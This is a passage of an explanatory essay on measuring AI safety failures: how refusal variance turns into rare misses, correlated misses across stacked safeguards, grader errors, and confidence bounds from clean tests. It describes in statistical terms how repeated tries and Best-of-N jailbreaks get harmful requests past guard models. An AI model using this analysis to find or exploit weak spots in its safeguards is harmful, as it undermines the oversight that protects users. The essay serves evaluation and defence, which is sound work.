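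Refusals can also depend on the interface used to reach the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), which tested how models rate pseudo-scientific claims, reports that one model refused to score a racist statement in all 15 runs through one interface. The same version scored it every time through the developer interface. The refusal weakened in the next release. An auditor who switched interfaces between rounds would have mistaken the difference between interfaces for drift.

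Dai and colleagues checked the apparent change on abortion by sending several pages to GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model never repeated the page "Abortion", which it had recently begun to refuse, and it never refused an unrelated page about skilled workers. But it refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although the regular rounds had recorded no refusals of that page.

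## How does variance turn into severe misses?

Variance causes a miss when it pushes a harmful request's score below the threshold. A small change in the margin between the request's average score and the threshold can greatly change the chance of a miss. That chance also depends on how extreme the noise can get, which is hard to measure. Whether the misses are severe depends on how close the most harmful requests score to the threshold, which short stability tests can't show.

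### From a margin to a miss probability

Suppose a harmful request has an average score μ, and its score varies from one try to the next with standard deviation σ. The system misses the request whenever the score falls below the threshold t. If the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), then

miss probability = Φ((t − μ) / σ) = Φ(−margin / σ),

where the margin is μ − t and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The same picture fits an assistant's own refusals if one imagines a hidden score behind them.

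The probability of a miss depends only on the ratio of the margin to σ. With a threshold of 0.50, a request that averages 0.80 with σ = 0.10 has a margin of 3σ, and the system misses it 0.13% of the time. Suppose an update raises σ to 0.15 but leaves the average alone, so a developer who monitors only average scores sees no change. The margin is then 2σ, and the miss probability is 2.3%, about 17 times as high.

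The same 50% increase in σ has a proportionally larger effect on requests further from the threshold. It reduces a margin of 6σ to 4σ, which raises the miss probability from about one in a billion to one in 32,000. Small probabilities matter at scale. In an example from Angell and colleagues, a service receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and so produces one harmful reply a day on average. In the margin model, that chance corresponds to a margin of about 4.75σ. If σ rose by 10%, the service would produce about eight harmful replies a day.

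σ has to include every source of variation that occurs in use. Suppose repeated runs of one wording vary with a standard deviation of 0.05, while the average scores of different wordings vary with a standard deviation of 0.12. If the two are independent, their variances add:

σ = √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13.

If the margin is 0.39, a developer who tests only one typical wording repeatedly will calculate a margin of 7.8σ and expect practically no misses. Scores vary more across all wordings, so the same margin is only 3σ and the miss probability is 0.13%. The misses are spread very unevenly across wordings. About six wordings in 10,000 have an average score below the threshold and get through more often than not, while most of the others practically never do.

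### How much depends on the bell curve

The factor of 17 comes from assuming that the noise is normally distributed. The table gives miss probabilities for other kinds of noise with the same average and σ.

| Shape of the noise | Margin 2σ | Margin 3σ | Margin 5σ | Increase from 3σ to 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Normal | 2.3% | 0.13% | 0.00003% | 17 times |
| Logistic | 2.6% | 0.43% | 0.012% | 6 times |
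| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 2.0% | 0.69% | 0.16% | 3 times |
| Worst possible | 20% | 10% | 3.8% | 2 times |

Uniform noise is never more than about 1.7σ from the average, so it causes no misses at these margins. The logistic and Student's t distributions produce extreme values more often than the normal distribution does. The last row shows the highest probability possible under any distribution, which Cantelli's inequality gives as 1/(1 + k²) for a margin of kσ.

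At 2σ the normal, logistic and t distributions nearly agree, so a developer could hardly tell them apart with a short test. At 5σ the t distribution gives more than 5,000 times as many misses as the normal. Heavier tails make the miss probability at a large margin much higher, but less sensitive to changes in σ.

Some guard models' scores don't follow a bell curve at all. The reasoning guard described earlier, for example, gave scores that were nearly all zero or one. Suppose such a model gives a harmful request a score of 1 on 99% of runs and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.99 and σ is about 0.10, so a threshold of 0.5 leaves a margin of 4.9σ. The normal formula then predicts less than one miss in two million runs, but the true rate is one in 100. Counting the decisions directly avoids this error but takes many runs when misses are rare.

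### The same average, two different systems

Miss probability varies across wordings and requests, and an average doesn't show how much. If 10,000 harmful requests have an average miss probability of 0.1%, they could be an "even" population, where every request has that probability. They could also be a "concentrated" one, where 100 requests have a miss probability of 10% and the other 9,900 have a miss probability of zero.

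| | Even | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Expected misses, one try per request | 10 | 10 |
| Expected misses, 100 tries per request | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Requests missed at least once in 100 tries | 952 (9.5%) | 100 (1.0%) |
| Requests with different decisions on two tries | 20 | 18 |

The expected number of misses is the same in both populations because it depends only on the average miss probability. But a request with miss probability p has a 1 − (1 − p)^N chance of getting through at least once in N tries. For 100 tries, this is 1 − 0.999^100, or 9.5%, for each request in the even population. In the concentrated population, it is nearly 100% for the weak requests and zero for the rest. The last row shows that running each request twice would barely distinguish the two populations.

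Now suppose that ten of the 10,000 requests are severe, and that users try each one 100 times. In the even population, about one of the ten gets through at least once. In the concentrated population, none do if all ten are among the 9,900, and practically all do if they are among the weak 100. Neither the average miss rate nor the flip rate shows which is the case. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) argues that a company expecting a million queries has to account for the one-in-a-million query, so the highest miss probabilities matter more than a typical one.

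Two small open models were much closer to the concentrated case. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) gave them 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a test set based on risk categories in regulations and policies. They collected five replies to each prompt, then 150 more in a separate run.

| | Unsafe replies, 5 tries | Unsafe replies, 150 tries | Prompts with an unsafe reply, 5 tries | Prompts with an unsafe reply, 150 tries |
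|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n E4B | 0.63% | 0.63% | 84 | 290 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.50% | 7.54% | 771 | 1,554 |

If every prompt had Gemma's average unsafe-reply rate of 0.63%, about 61% would have produced an unsafe reply within 150 tries. Only 5% did, and those prompts produced one on about 12% of tries. The short run estimated the average rate well but found only 76 of the 290 prompts that failed in the long one. The exact counts are uncertain because the automatic grader and a human agreed on only 80% of 200 replies.

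### A law for repeated tries

A real set of requests has many different miss probabilities, not just two. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe them with a Beta distribution, a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density at p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1),

and its mean is α/(α + β). The chance that N independent tries of one request produce no miss is (1 − p)^N. Multiplying the density by this factor just adds N to β, and integrating over all values of p gives

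share never missed in N tries = [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) / Γ(α + β + N)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large N, the second bracket is close to N^(−α), so

share missed at least once ≈ 1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α).

The smaller the parameter α, the more the miss probabilities are concentrated near zero. Each tenfold increase in the number of tries divides the share of requests not yet missed by 10^α, which is 10 when α is 1 but only 1.26 when α is 0.1. The table compares three populations with the same average miss probability of 1%, using the exact formula for the two Beta distributions.

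| Tries per request | Every request at 1% | Beta(1, 99) | Beta(0.1, 9.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 50.3% | 21.7% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 91.0% | 37.3% |
| 10,000 | 100% | 99.0% | 50.2% |

Under Beta(0.1, 9.9), about a third of requests have a miss probability below one in a million, and a few with much higher probabilities account for most of the average. Fewer requests ever get through than in the other two populations, but the number keeps rising slowly through any practical amount of testing.

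The power law also holds for some distributions other than the Beta. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that, over repeated attempts at benchmark problems, a power law with exponent b appears if and only if the density of single-try success probabilities behaves like p^(b − 1) near zero. A "success" in that paper corresponds to a miss here, and for a Beta distribution, b is α. The growth in misses over very many tries therefore depends on the requests that look safest in a short test.

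Feng and colleagues checked the fit on 159 harmful queries, using 12 combinations of jailbreak method, model and grader. Nine combinations passed a standard statistical test, with α between 0.15 and 1.44. The other three had borderline results or too many queries with success rates near 0 or 1. α also depends on the grader. For one method on Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.81 with one grader and 0.54 with the other. Passing the test with 159 queries is modest support for the Beta curve, and the support is weaker near zero, because requests with miss probabilities of one in a million and one in a billion produce practically identical data.

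A Beta distribution also implies that every request gets through eventually. To avoid this, Feng and colleagues offer a version in which a share π of requests has a miss probability of exactly zero:

share missed at least once ≈ (1 − π) × (1 − Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)).

This curve levels off at 1 − π. It can be hard to tell a large π from a small α. In the 10,000-try experiment by Angell and colleagues, Olmo 3 gave no harmful reply to about four-fifths of queries. Those queries might never produce a harmful reply, or might do so only very rarely. The law also assumes that tries are independent and that the system doesn't change. A company that bans an account after a few flagged requests keeps N small for that user, but not for all users together.

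### Layers that miss the same requests

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues for several layers of protection, or "defence in depth", because no single safety technique is reliable enough. If two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests and fail independently, only 0.01% (1% × 1%) get past both.

Engineers of critical software once hoped for the same result from running several separately written versions of a program. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain why it fails, using a model by Eckhardt and Lee that applies equally well to safeguards. Let p be the difficulty of a request, meaning the chance that a layer misses it. Even if the layers' errors on that request are independent, both miss it with probability p², and averaging over all requests gives

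P(both miss) = mean of p² = (mean of p)² + variance of p.

The first term is the answer under full independence. The second is positive whenever some requests are harder than others. If p follows the Beta(0.1, 9.9) distribution above, its mean is 0.01 and its variance is 0.0009, so

P(both miss) = 0.0001 + 0.0009 = 0.001.

In this calculation, two layers that each miss 1% of requests together miss 0.1%, ten times what they would miss if their misses were independent. This happens even though the calculation doesn't assume that the layers share any code, training data or noise. Requests that get past the first layer tend to be hard ones, so the second layer misses 10% of them rather than 1%. A third layer of the same kind would miss 17.5% of the requests that got past the first two. Similarly, a user who has just got a request through a single layer has a 10% chance of getting it through again.

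Littlewood and colleagues also describe a 1980s experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Systems that needed two of three versions to be right were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. But some of these systems were less reliable than some single versions, so the average benefit doesn't guarantee that a particular combination is good.

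If two layers find different requests hard, and p is the difficulty for one and q for the other, then

P(both miss) = (mean of p) × (mean of q) + covariance of p and q.

A negative covariance, where requests that are hard for one layer tend to be easy for the other, does even better than independence.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether safeguards miss independently, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and both missed the same 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. When one of these models was combined with a set of fixed text rules, both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Shared difficulty accounted for 32% to 62% of the two models' excess joint misses, depending on how Yang estimated it. The test did not include attackers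 who adapt to the safeguards and would look for requests that get past both layers.

### Does instability matter for grave harms?

A developer could still doubt that this variance leads to severe misses. In Larsen's test, copyright requests were by far the least stable and self-harm requests the most stable. If safety training keeps the most serious requests far from the refusal threshold, most flips will happen on requests where a miss does little damage.

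The margin model partly supports this objection. Suppose a service receives a million borderline requests with a margin of 1σ and 10,000 severe ones with a margin of 5σ. With normal noise, the service misses about 159,000 of the borderline requests, but the expected number of severe misses is only 0.003. The objection is weaker if extreme scores are more common. With the t distribution from the earlier table, the expected number of severe misses is 16.

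Larsen's data can't show which of these figures is closer to reality. The keyword search assigned no specific type of harm to 292 of the 876 requests. Instability also occurs outside copyright. One published example, a request for harmful instructions, received three refusals, nine partial answers and eight full answers in 20 tries.

Twenty tries are also far too few to measure the probabilities that matter for severe harm. The chance of seeing no miss in 20 independent tries is (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when

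p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139.

So 20 clean runs of a request show, with 95% confidence, only that its miss probability is below about 14%.

Pooling several requests gives a tighter limit on their average miss probability, but not on the highest one. If 15 requests each had 20 runs without a miss, the 300 runs would put the average miss probability below about 1%, but one request could still miss almost 14% of the time if the others never did. High stability on self-harm requests is therefore evidence that their margins are larger than those of copyright requests, but not that those margins are large enough for a service with millions of users.

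### When variance predicts severe misses

Variance is a useful warning when severe requests have average scores only a few σ above the threshold, because an increase in σ then raises their miss probability by a large factor. To detect this risk, a developer has to measure variation on severe requests, across the wordings and contexts that users will try. Measurements on copyright requests, or on one wording of a severe request, can be badly misleading.

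Variance is a misleading warning sign for severe requests whose average score is below the threshold, because more noise means fewer misses. Suppose the threshold is 0.50 and a well-disguised request has an average score of 0.40. If the noise is normally distributed, the classifier misses the request 97.7% of the time with σ = 0.05 and 84% of the time with σ = 0.10. A perfectly consistent classifier would miss it every time.

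Flip rates don't show whether a system usually stops a request or usually misses it. Two runs on the same request disagree 9.5% of the time whether the miss probability is 5% or 95%. If a request never flips, the system may always stop it or always let it through, so a developer also has to record which decision it received.

The difference between the miss probability and the chance that two runs disagree matters most when an attacker disguises a request and so lowers its average score. As the average falls from 3σ above the threshold to 3σ below it, the chance of disagreement rises from about 0.3% to 50% and then falls back to 0.3%, while the miss probability rises throughout, from 0.13% to 99.87%.

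## How do grading errors distort a measured miss rate?

The grader that counts misses also makes errors. Random errors make a system look less consistent than it is, and systematic errors shift the measured miss rate. When harmful replies are very rare, nearly everything the grader flags is a false alarm, and a statistical correction can't reliably recover the true rate. People then have to check the flagged replies, but they disagree with each other about what counts as harmful.

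### Grading noise that looks like enforcement variance

Suppose an assistant refuses a request on all 20 tries, and the grader randomly mislabels 1% of refusals as compliance. The chance of at least one wrong label is 1 − 0.99^20, or 18%. If the assistant refused every request this consistently, the measured flip rate would still be 18%, about the same as Larsen measured for the most stable of four models. Grading noise caused at least some of Larsen's flips. The two graders Larsen compared agreed on 89.0% of labels, a kappa of 0.62 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

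Some of this noise comes from settings that nobody chose. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined aisev, an open-source tool that Japan's AI Safety Institute released to help companies test the safety of their AI systems. The tool called its grader without setting a temperature, so the provider applied its default of 1.0. On borderline items, the pass-or-fail verdict differed in up to about 50% of 20 identical runs, so a single verdict can be close to random.

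Setting the temperature to zero reduced the flips but didn't eliminate them. Tamba made 690 calls to graders from two providers, and one or two of seven borderline items still received mixed verdicts. Seven items chosen for being borderline are weak evidence of how often ordinary verdicts flip. But a company may base a product release decision on one run of such a tool. Users also can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8.

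*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) is a larger study, but it covers general quality rankings rather than safety. Four graders each compared pairs of replies ten times at temperature zero. Their verdicts flipped 0.13% to 9.7% of the time, depending on the grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall, but about 40% on items where its verdict ever changed. The noise largely averaged out over hundreds of items, and Gemini's top-ranked models were the same in every run.

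Repeating and averaging grades, as *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) recommends for inconsistent safety graders, reduces random noise but not systematic errors.

### An audit of safety graders

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, tested four graders, including Llama Guard 3, against human labels. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, either directly or with one of four jailbreak methods. A fifth grader, StrongREJECT, picked out the replies it considered harmful. People labelled 6,642 of these from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful.

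The audit covered three ways in which a safety test can differ from the data used to validate a grader. Jailbreaks can produce garbled text, assistants differ in style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. All three affected accuracy, and they interacted. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, HarmBench's grader was right only 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to direct requests, but 58% of the time on those from a larger Gemma model. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Moving the threshold didn't help much, because the graders also ranked replies badly. The grader JailJudge had an AUC between 48% and 64% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies, depending on the attack.

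These graders would do much better in an ordinary test, because the audit left out every reply that StrongREJECT scored as safe, including most plain refusals, which are easy to grade. The audit measured how well a second grader can separate real harm from false alarms among replies that StrongREJECT had already flagged. Nobody labelled the replies that StrongREJECT passed, so the audit can't show how many harmful replies StrongREJECT missed.

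StrongREJECT's flags were often wrong. By the paper's counts, people rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged replies (22%) as harmful. The paper also gives the harmful share as 78%, but that doesn't match its counts or its statement that the most harmless rating was the most common.

A grader's false alarms accumulate when a test makes many attempts. One jailbreak method, Best-of-N, sends up to 10,000 altered versions of a request and counts as successful if the grader flags any reply. In one comparison, it looked like the most effective attack but became the least effective when the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the share of its flags that were correct.

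### Correcting for an imperfect grader

If a tester knows how often the grader errs, a simple formula can correct the measured rate. Let r be the true share of replies that are harmful. The grader's sensitivity, s, is the share of harmful replies it flags, and its false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless replies it flags. Then

measured rate = s × r + f × (1 − r),

and solving for r gives

true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

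Rogan and Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model graders. Suppose a grader with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 5% of replies. The corrected rate is (0.05 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 4.5%, so grading errors barely change the measured rate here.

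A grader's error rates have to apply to the replies being tested. Human labels are expensive, so testers are often tempted to measure the rates once and reuse them for several models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how this can fail, using graders that marked exam answers. On biology questions, one grader's s − f was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models could lead a tester to conclude confidently that the worse model was better. A developer comparing two versions of an assistant therefore needs human labels for replies from both.

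### One harmful reply in 100,000

Suppose one reply in 100,000 is harmful, and the grader correctly flags 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 harmless ones. The table shows the expected results for a million replies.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless | 1,000 | 998,990 | 999,990 |

The grader flags about 1,009 replies, and only nine of them are harmful. The measured rate is about 0.1%, roughly 100 times the true rate.

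The correction gives the right answer if the tester knows the false-alarm rate exactly. But the formula subtracts two nearly equal numbers, so a tiny error in either one causes a large relative error in the result. Here is the corrected rate for the same data at different assumed false-alarm rates.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Corrected rate per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|
| 0.090% | 12 |
| 0.099% | 2.1 |
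| 0.100% (correct) | 1.0 |
| 0.101% | −0.1 |
| 0.110% | −10 |

A negative rate is impossible, so researchers usually replace a negative estimate with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviews of scientific papers made similar points, and set the estimate to zero whenever the measured rate fell below the false-alarm rate of 3.2%. In a safety test, readers could mistake such a zero for a perfect record when the grader is too inaccurate to measure the rate.

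Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty. If m is the measured rate among n graded replies, and people have labelled n₀ harmless and n₁ harmful replies to estimate the grader's error rates, then

variance of the corrected rate ≈ [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − r)² × f(1 − f)/n₀ + r² × s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

The first term comes from the test itself. In a million replies, the number of false alarms varies by about 32 from one sample to the next, compared with only nine true flags. Even if the grader's error rates were known exactly, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 3.5 per 100,000, or 3.5 times the true rate.

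The second term, which comes from uncertainty about the grader's false-positive rate, adds more error. If people had labelled 10,000 harmless replies, the grader would have flagged about ten of them, give or take three. That uncertainty alone gives a standard error of 35 per 100,000. Reducing this error to half the true miss rate would take about 50 million labelled replies. The third term, which comes from uncertainty about the grader's sensitivity, hardly matters because it is multiplied by r².

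Small labelled samples can leave a corrected estimate imprecise even when the outcome is common. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 48 labelled replies per condition to correct the difference between two test conditions, and the resulting interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 percentage points.

The correction also cannot help when an automatic check flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes tests of a food-ordering agent in which the automatic check passed all 100 conversations, although people found 23 defects in them. The check looked only for crashes and a short, fixed list of errors, and ignored the problems the grader had noted.

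### Checking the flagged replies

A second check on the flagged replies works better than a formula. In the example, people would read about 1,009 replies instead of a million. If they judge every reply correctly, they confirm nine. Dividing nine by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true figure of ten per million, without using the grader's false-alarm rate.

The second check has to be much stricter than the first. If reviewers wrongly confirm 5% of the 1,000 false alarms, they add 50 false cases to the nine real ones. Wrongly confirming 0.1% would add only one. In the ICML audit, the researchers reviewed 90 of the outside workers' labels and agreed with 95% of them on whether the reply was harmful. That may be adequate for comparing attacks, but finding nine harmful replies among 1,000 false alarms would require several reviewers per reply and a way to settle disagreements.

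Running the same grader again is cheaper, but text that misleads a grader once will often mislead it again. If its false alarms were purely random, a second run would repeat only about one of the 1,000 and confirm about eight of the nine harmful replies. A different model may not help either, since the audit found that other graders did little better than chance on flagged replies. Agreement among several graders is also weak evidence that a flag is correct, because the graders shared mistakes. On replies that every other grader had judged wrongly, three graders' accuracy fell from 51–59% to 17–30%.

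Checking the flagged replies can't find the harmful reply that the grader passed. Reading a random sample of the other 999,000 replies would almost certainly miss it too, so testers have to estimate the grader's sensitivity using replies already known to be harmful. Those may be easier to recognise than real misses. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that graders spot explicit violence better than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. If a grader's sensitivity to a subtle type of severe harm were 30% instead of 90%, nine confirmed cases would imply 30 harmful replies per million instead of ten.

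### When people disagree about the label

These calculations all assume that every reply has a true label. Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people either agree on the label or settle disagreements by a rule fixed in advance. People often disagree on difficult cases. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators who labelled the same 225 prompts as harmful or safe reached a kappa of only 0.55. The researchers had picked borderline prompts that a strong guard model had misclassified, so agreement on typical prompts is probably higher.

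*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of disagreement between annotators. Annotators may misunderstand the task, for example by judging the user's request when they should judge the reply. The policy may be unclear, for example if it bans offensive language without specifying whether a teacher may quote it. Or annotators may understand the policy and still hold different values. Better training can fix misunderstandings and clearer rules can fix an unclear policy, but a difference in values requires a decision about whose view should count. A majority vote produces a single label in all three cases, so the label doesn't show which problem caused the disagreement.

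Values also vary between places and groups. *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that annotators' demographics influenced how they labelled harmful posts about US elections. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, argue that no definition of harm is universally valid, and note that AdvBench includes questions about drugs that are illegal only in some countries. They recommend limiting test sets to content that most or all developers consider harmful.

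A reply has a true label only relative to a policy and a procedure for applying it. Suppose a test covers a million replies, and three reviewers read each one that is flagged. A majority calls nine replies harmful, but all three reviewers agree on only four. The measured rate is then nine per million if a majority decides the label and four per million if the reviewers must be unanimous. Testing more replies would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together, so a tester has to choose the rule in advance and report how often reviewers disagreed.

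The grading rule also affects which misses count as severe. In the ICML audit, a reply could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail. This rule suits a test of refusals, but it would overstate the number of severe misses if most of the instructions were useless. Reviewers may easily agree that a policy forbids help with a biological weapon, but only a specialist can judge whether a particular reply would help someone build one.

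## What can be concluded from few incidents, or none?

If a test finds no misses, the true miss rate is probably below three divided by the number of independent tries. That limit is useful for harms that appear in one reply in 100, but a test of ordinary size gives almost no information about harms that appear in one in 100,000. Real use covers far more requests than any test, but people notice and report only some misses, so a low count of incidents may just reflect poor detection.

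### No misses in n tries

The 14% limit found earlier for 20 clean runs comes from a formula that works for any number n of independent tries. The upper limit is the miss probability p at which a clean result has only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Taking logarithms of both sides gives np ≈ 3, which leads to the "rule of three":

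95% upper limit ≈ 3 / n.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this to public safety tests. AdvBench has 520 prompts, so a model that gives no harmful replies to them has a harm rate below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. The largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model with no harmful replies to those would have a rate below 0.14%, or one in 701, with the same confidence. The 95% means that if many testers calculated such limits, at least 95% of the limits would be above the true rate. The chance that one particular model's rate is below its limit also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

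Clopper and Pearson published an exact interval in 1934 that works for any number of misses. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, use it to bound how often a model gives a harmful reply to one prompt. For x misses in n tries, the 95% interval runs from p_low to p_high, where

Σ C(n, k) p_low^k (1 − p_low)^(n − k) = 0.025, summed from k = x to n

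Σ C(n, k) p_high^k (1 − p_high)^(n − k) = 0.025, summed from k = 0 to x.

When a test finds x misses, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from the rate at which x or more misses would have a 2.5% chance to the rate at which x or fewer would. With two misses in four tries, the interval runs from 7% to 93%, so the test rules out very little.

This interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the rule of three puts the whole 5% at the top. With no misses in 520 tries, the two-sided upper limit is 0.71% and the one-sided limit is 0.57%, so anyone comparing limits from two reports has to check which version each used. A few misses raise the one-sided limit only moderately, to 0.91% with one miss in 520 tries and 1.5% with three.

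If a sample contains no misses, the lower limit on the miss rate is zero, however large the sample is. Nazeri and colleagues sampled a model's replies to one prompt and found no harmful replies at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0, so only the test at 1.0 showed that the model could give a harmful reply.

### How much should a clean test change a tester's mind?

Kaur calculates how often a model with a given miss rate would pass a test without a single miss.

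| True miss rate | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

A model that misses one request in 1,000 would get through a 520-prompt test without a miss 59.4% of the time, and it takes 2,995 prompts to bring this below 5%. The 59.4% is not the probability that a model that has passed the test has this miss rate.

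To find how far a clean result should shift a tester's beliefs, Kaur compares two possibilities, a miss rate of p and a rate half as high. A clean test multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n ≈ e^(−np/2).

With 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, this factor is 0.77, so a tester who started with even odds would now give the higher rate a 44% chance, only slightly less than before. With p = 1%, the factor is 0.07 and the chance falls to 7%.

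One miss in n prompts multiplies the odds that the miss rate is p rather than p/2 by about 2e^(−np/2). For 520 prompts and p = 0.1%, that factor is 1.54, which raises an even chance to 61%. A single miss is stronger evidence than a clean test when np is below about 0.69, which for 520 prompts means p below 0.13%. At higher rates, the clean test is stronger evidence.

Kaur points out that at a rate of 1%, a clean test carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed failure. But at that rate both results favour the safer model. It would produce 2.6 misses on average and the less safe model 5.2, so even a single miss points to the safer one. The two results support opposite conclusions only when the rate is below about 0.27%. Kaur also notes that a reproduced failure settles whether the model can give the harmful reply at all, which a clean test can't do.

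If harm is rare enough, no affordable test is informative. Suppose a tester can use at most N independent prompts and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds of the higher rate. That is possible only if p is above

p_min ≈ 2 × ln 2 / N ≈ 1.4 / N.

Kaur sets N at 100,000, which puts the boundary at 1.4 in 100,000. Higher stakes require more evidence. If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe start even, a clean result has to cut those odds to one in 100. That takes 9,204 prompts when p is 0.1% and 921,028 when it is 0.001%. For harms rarer than the boundary, Kaur recommends relying on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

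Skilled red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses, can provide some of that evidence. Suppose a team would break an unsafe model in 90% of campaigns and an acceptable one in 10%. One failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth (0.1/0.9), about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at p = 0.1%. If the team would also break the acceptable model in 85% of campaigns, a failed campaign cuts the odds only to two-thirds (0.1/0.15). Kaur invented these rates. To measure its own rates, a team needs a model it knows is unsafe. A campaign of 100 attempts counts as one try, because each attempt builds on the last.

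The ceiling of 100,000 prompts is an assumption about cost. In the experiment described earlier, Angell and colleagues sampled more than three million replies from each model, but to only 313 queries. Repeated tries of one query aren't independent evidence about harmful requests in general.

### Repeated and related prompts

Statisticians measure the cost of repetition with the design effect. If each of m replies to a prompt has variance v, and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their total is

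mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of replies by it gives the effective sample size, which is roughly how many independent tries the test is worth. For 313 prompts sampled ten times each, with a correlation of 0.5,

design effect = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5

effective sample size = 3,130 / 5.5 ≈ 569.

If none of the 3,130 replies is harmful, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.5% on the rate of harmful replies, compared with 0.1% if the replies were independent. By this measure, even 10,000 replies per prompt would be equivalent to only about 626 independent tries.

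Kaur warns that using the effective sample size in this way is only an approximation and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own miss probability drawn from a Beta distribution. With the same correlation of 0.5, that model gives an upper limit of 0.33% for ten replies per prompt and 0.10% for 10,000. The approximation is therefore cautious when there are no misses, but the model's figures depend on the Beta distribution being right for very small probabilities. A test with no misses can't show what the correlation is either, because every reply received the same label, so the tester has to take a value from another test that did find misses.

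The penalty applies only to conclusions about queries outside the test. Every reply counts in full toward estimates for the 313 queries themselves, so Angell and colleagues could measure small probabilities for each one while learning much less about other queries.

Different prompts can also be related, for example if the test's writers built many of them from one template. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts, and finding no harmful responses would put the harm rate below 1.9% instead of 0.57%.

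Published results often lack the detail needed for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reports that four of 328 prompts drew a reply more harmful than a fixed refusal. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five replies per prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 replies were harmful. If one bad reply was enough to count a prompt, the number could be from four to 20. Kaur looked at nine such documents from leading developers and found only one result with both an exact count of harmful cases and an exact total.

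These corrections don't help if the test requests differ from the ones users send. Kaur found that prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench resemble one another about three times as closely as they resemble real chatbot queries. Those queries were mostly ordinary, so the benchmarks may still be close to what attackers send. But a test with no misses puts an upper limit on the miss rate only for the kind of request it contains.

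### Updating on a few misses

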